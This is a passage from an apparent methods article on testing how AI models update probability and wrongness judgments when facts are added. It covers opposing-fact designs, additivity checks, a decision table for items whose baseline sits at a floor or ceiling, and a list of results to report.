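A weak opposing fact leaves both answers near the ceiling, while a very strong one pushes them toward the floor. The rise is largest when the two answers are equally far from 0.5, one above it and one below.

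The proposal to test AI models near an endpoint by using an opposing fact has a precedent in psychology. *Inhibitory Learning with Bidirectional Outcomes* (Chow, Lee and Lovibond, 2023) recounts an example from the psychologist Patricia Cheng. Researchers can find out whether a treatment causes headaches by giving it to people, but to find out whether it prevents headaches, they need people who would otherwise have one. Psychologists therefore test a preventive cue by presenting it together with a cause of the outcome.

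The same method can work for ratings. Suppose the latent judgment of the texting driver is 8, and the tester adds to both versions that the message was an emergency alert. If this lowers the judgment by 3 points, the baseline becomes 5, and an injury that adds 1.5 points raises it to 6.5. For a masked item, the shared fact must shift the judgment in the same direction as the target fact. If the latent judgment is 9, a shared mitigating fact that lowers it by 3 points gives a baseline of 6, and a mitigating target fact that lowers it by another 1.5 points gives 4.5.

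### When the two facts do not add up

The opposing-fact design shows how a model responds to the target fact when the opposing fact is present. To apply the result to the original case, the tester has to assume additivity, meaning that the target fact shifts the log-odds by the same amount with or without the opposing fact. Bayes' rule requires this only if the two facts are independent given whether the statement is true.

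Some opposing facts violate this condition. Suppose the statement is that a suspect was at the scene, and the target fact is that a witness saw the suspect there. Phone records that place the suspect in another city are separate evidence against the statement. But if the opposing fact is that the witness has very poor eyesight, it makes the target fact weaker evidence, so the correct update is smaller. For ratings of wrongness, no formula like Bayes' rule requires the effects of two facts to be additive.

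Chow and colleagues report that pairing a preventive cue with a new cause usually lowers people's expectation of the outcome by less than simple addition predicts. Some people appear to learn that the preventive cue blocks the effect of one particular cause, so for them it may have little effect on another.

Some language models do too. Igoe and colleagues found an average error of 7.54 decibans for the Qwen model without reasoning. The target fact in the example is worth 6 decibans, so an error of that size could hide it completely.

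A tester can check additivity on a similar case with a baseline near 0.5, where both facts have visible effects. A model that follows Bayes' rule would answer 0.50 with neither fact, 0.80 with the target fact, 0.05 with the opposing fact and 0.17 with both. The move from 0.05 to 0.17 is the same log-odds shift as the move from 0.50 to 0.80. If the model's answers depart from this pattern, the tester can still report the result from the version with the opposing fact but should not use it to estimate the update in the original case.

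The tester also needs to measure how strongly each model responds to the opposing fact. In the small models that Imran and colleagues tested, updates were typically less than half as large as the models' own probabilities implied. If a model makes only 40% of each correct shift, the opposing fact in the example would lower its answer to 0.968 and the target fact would raise it to 0.981, a change that is still hard to detect. A stronger opposing fact does not always help. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* reports that adding a low earlier score clearly changed some judges' ratings, but that its exact value made comparatively little difference.

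A target fact can appear to lower a model's probability even though the model read it as supporting evidence. This can happen if the model gives its earlier judgment less weight whenever it reads something new, as the models that Kawada and Kellis tested did with suggested answers. Suppose a model keeps 65% of its log-odds after each added fact. The opposing fact alone lowers its probability from 0.99 to 0.50. If it reads the target fact first and then the opposing fact, it discounts its original judgment twice and ends at 0.46.

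The tester can reduce this risk by adding an irrelevant fact of similar length to the version that lacks the target fact, so that both versions contain the same number of additions. The example then gives 0.26 without the target fact and 0.46 with it. Blandfort and colleagues used irrelevant sentences with similar grammar as a control. The opposing fact should also stay in the same position in both versions, because the order of the facts can change how strongly a model responds to them.

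### A procedure, a decision table and a reporting list

The procedure combines published methods with several proposals for judgment-update tests:

| Step | Source |
|---|---|
| Have people set the expected directions, and drop kinds of facts on which they disagree | Published: Chen and colleagues |
| Fix the smallest change that counts and exclude items without room for it | Published in medicine: Hubel and colleagues |
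| Repeat the original question to measure chance variation | Published: Blandfort and colleagues |
| Score the feasible items and report their coverage | Published in medicine, adapted for AI models |
| Calculate bounds for all items | Manski's method, with its use for infeasible items a proposal |
| Reverse the fact or choose a milder case | Published designs, with their use to rescue infeasible items a proposal |
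| Add the same opposing fact to both versions | Proposal based on experiments on causal learning |
| Check that the effects of the two facts add up | Published for experimental evidence: Igoe and colleagues |

Missing answers also matter, because a tester cannot classify an item without a valid baseline. In the study by Jenkins and Cardei, 12 of 280 combinations of model and question had no valid forecast for at least one level of evidence. All 12 came from two Claude models, and almost all the gaps occurred when the models had little or no context. Dropping such items can change the population, just as dropping infeasible items does.

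The right treatment of an item depends on its baseline and on how the second answer behaves:

| Situation | How to score it | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Enough headroom, and the baseline is not at an endpoint | As an ordinary item | Nothing further |
| Some headroom, but less than the expected shift | By direction only, since the scale may cut the shift short | A milder case or an opposing fact |
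| No headroom, and the answer does not move | As infeasible, and include it in the bounds | An opposing fact if the effects add up, otherwise a milder case or a comparative question |
| Baseline at the opposite endpoint, and the answer does not move | As undetermined, because the item may be masked | A stronger fact, or a shared fact that moves both answers into the scale |
| The model is rightly certain of a probability of 0 or 1 | As a test of stability, with "no change" as the expected result | Nothing further |
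| The answer moves the wrong way by more than chance explains | As a failure, even if the item is infeasible | A check of the expected direction |
| No valid baseline | As missing, in a separate count | A clearer answer format |

The published results should include:

- The share of baselines at each endpoint, for every model. The medical study *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure* uses a common convention that a floor or ceiling effect is present when more than 15% of people get the lowest or highest score. By this standard, all eight models in Wang and Koch's study had a floor effect, a ceiling effect or both. The convention comes from questionnaires for patients, so a lower share is no guarantee that a judgment-update test has enough room.
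- The rule for infeasible items, the smallest change that counts, and confirmation that the tester fixed both before seeing any second answers. The rule that Chen and colleagues set for edits on which annotators disagreed was to report them as "not measurable", because a result with a wide margin of error would still imply that there was something well defined to measure.
- The rate of correct updates on feasible items, the coverage, and the results when infeasible items count as failures and as successes. The tester should give these figures for each model and for each main kind of case.
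- The number of wrong-way moves on feasible and infeasible items, next to the number that occurred when the tester repeated the original question. If the test also includes irrelevant facts, the tester should report how often they changed the answer. Chen and colleagues never report a judge's response to important edits without its response to unimportant ones, because a judge that changes its verdict after any edit would otherwise look highly sensitive.
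- Raw changes alongside any changes that the tester has rescaled by headroom, as Jenkins and Cardei recommend.
- The number of excluded items and invalid answers, by model, reason and kind of case. Chen and colleagues discarded 24.2% of their edits before annotation but could not say how many of each kind, because their program recorded only the reasons. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, the share of trials without a full set of valid scores ranged from zero for GPT-4.1 to 27.4% for Llama-3.2-3B.
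- The results of redesigned items, separately from those of the original items, with the outcome of any check that the effects of the two facts add up.
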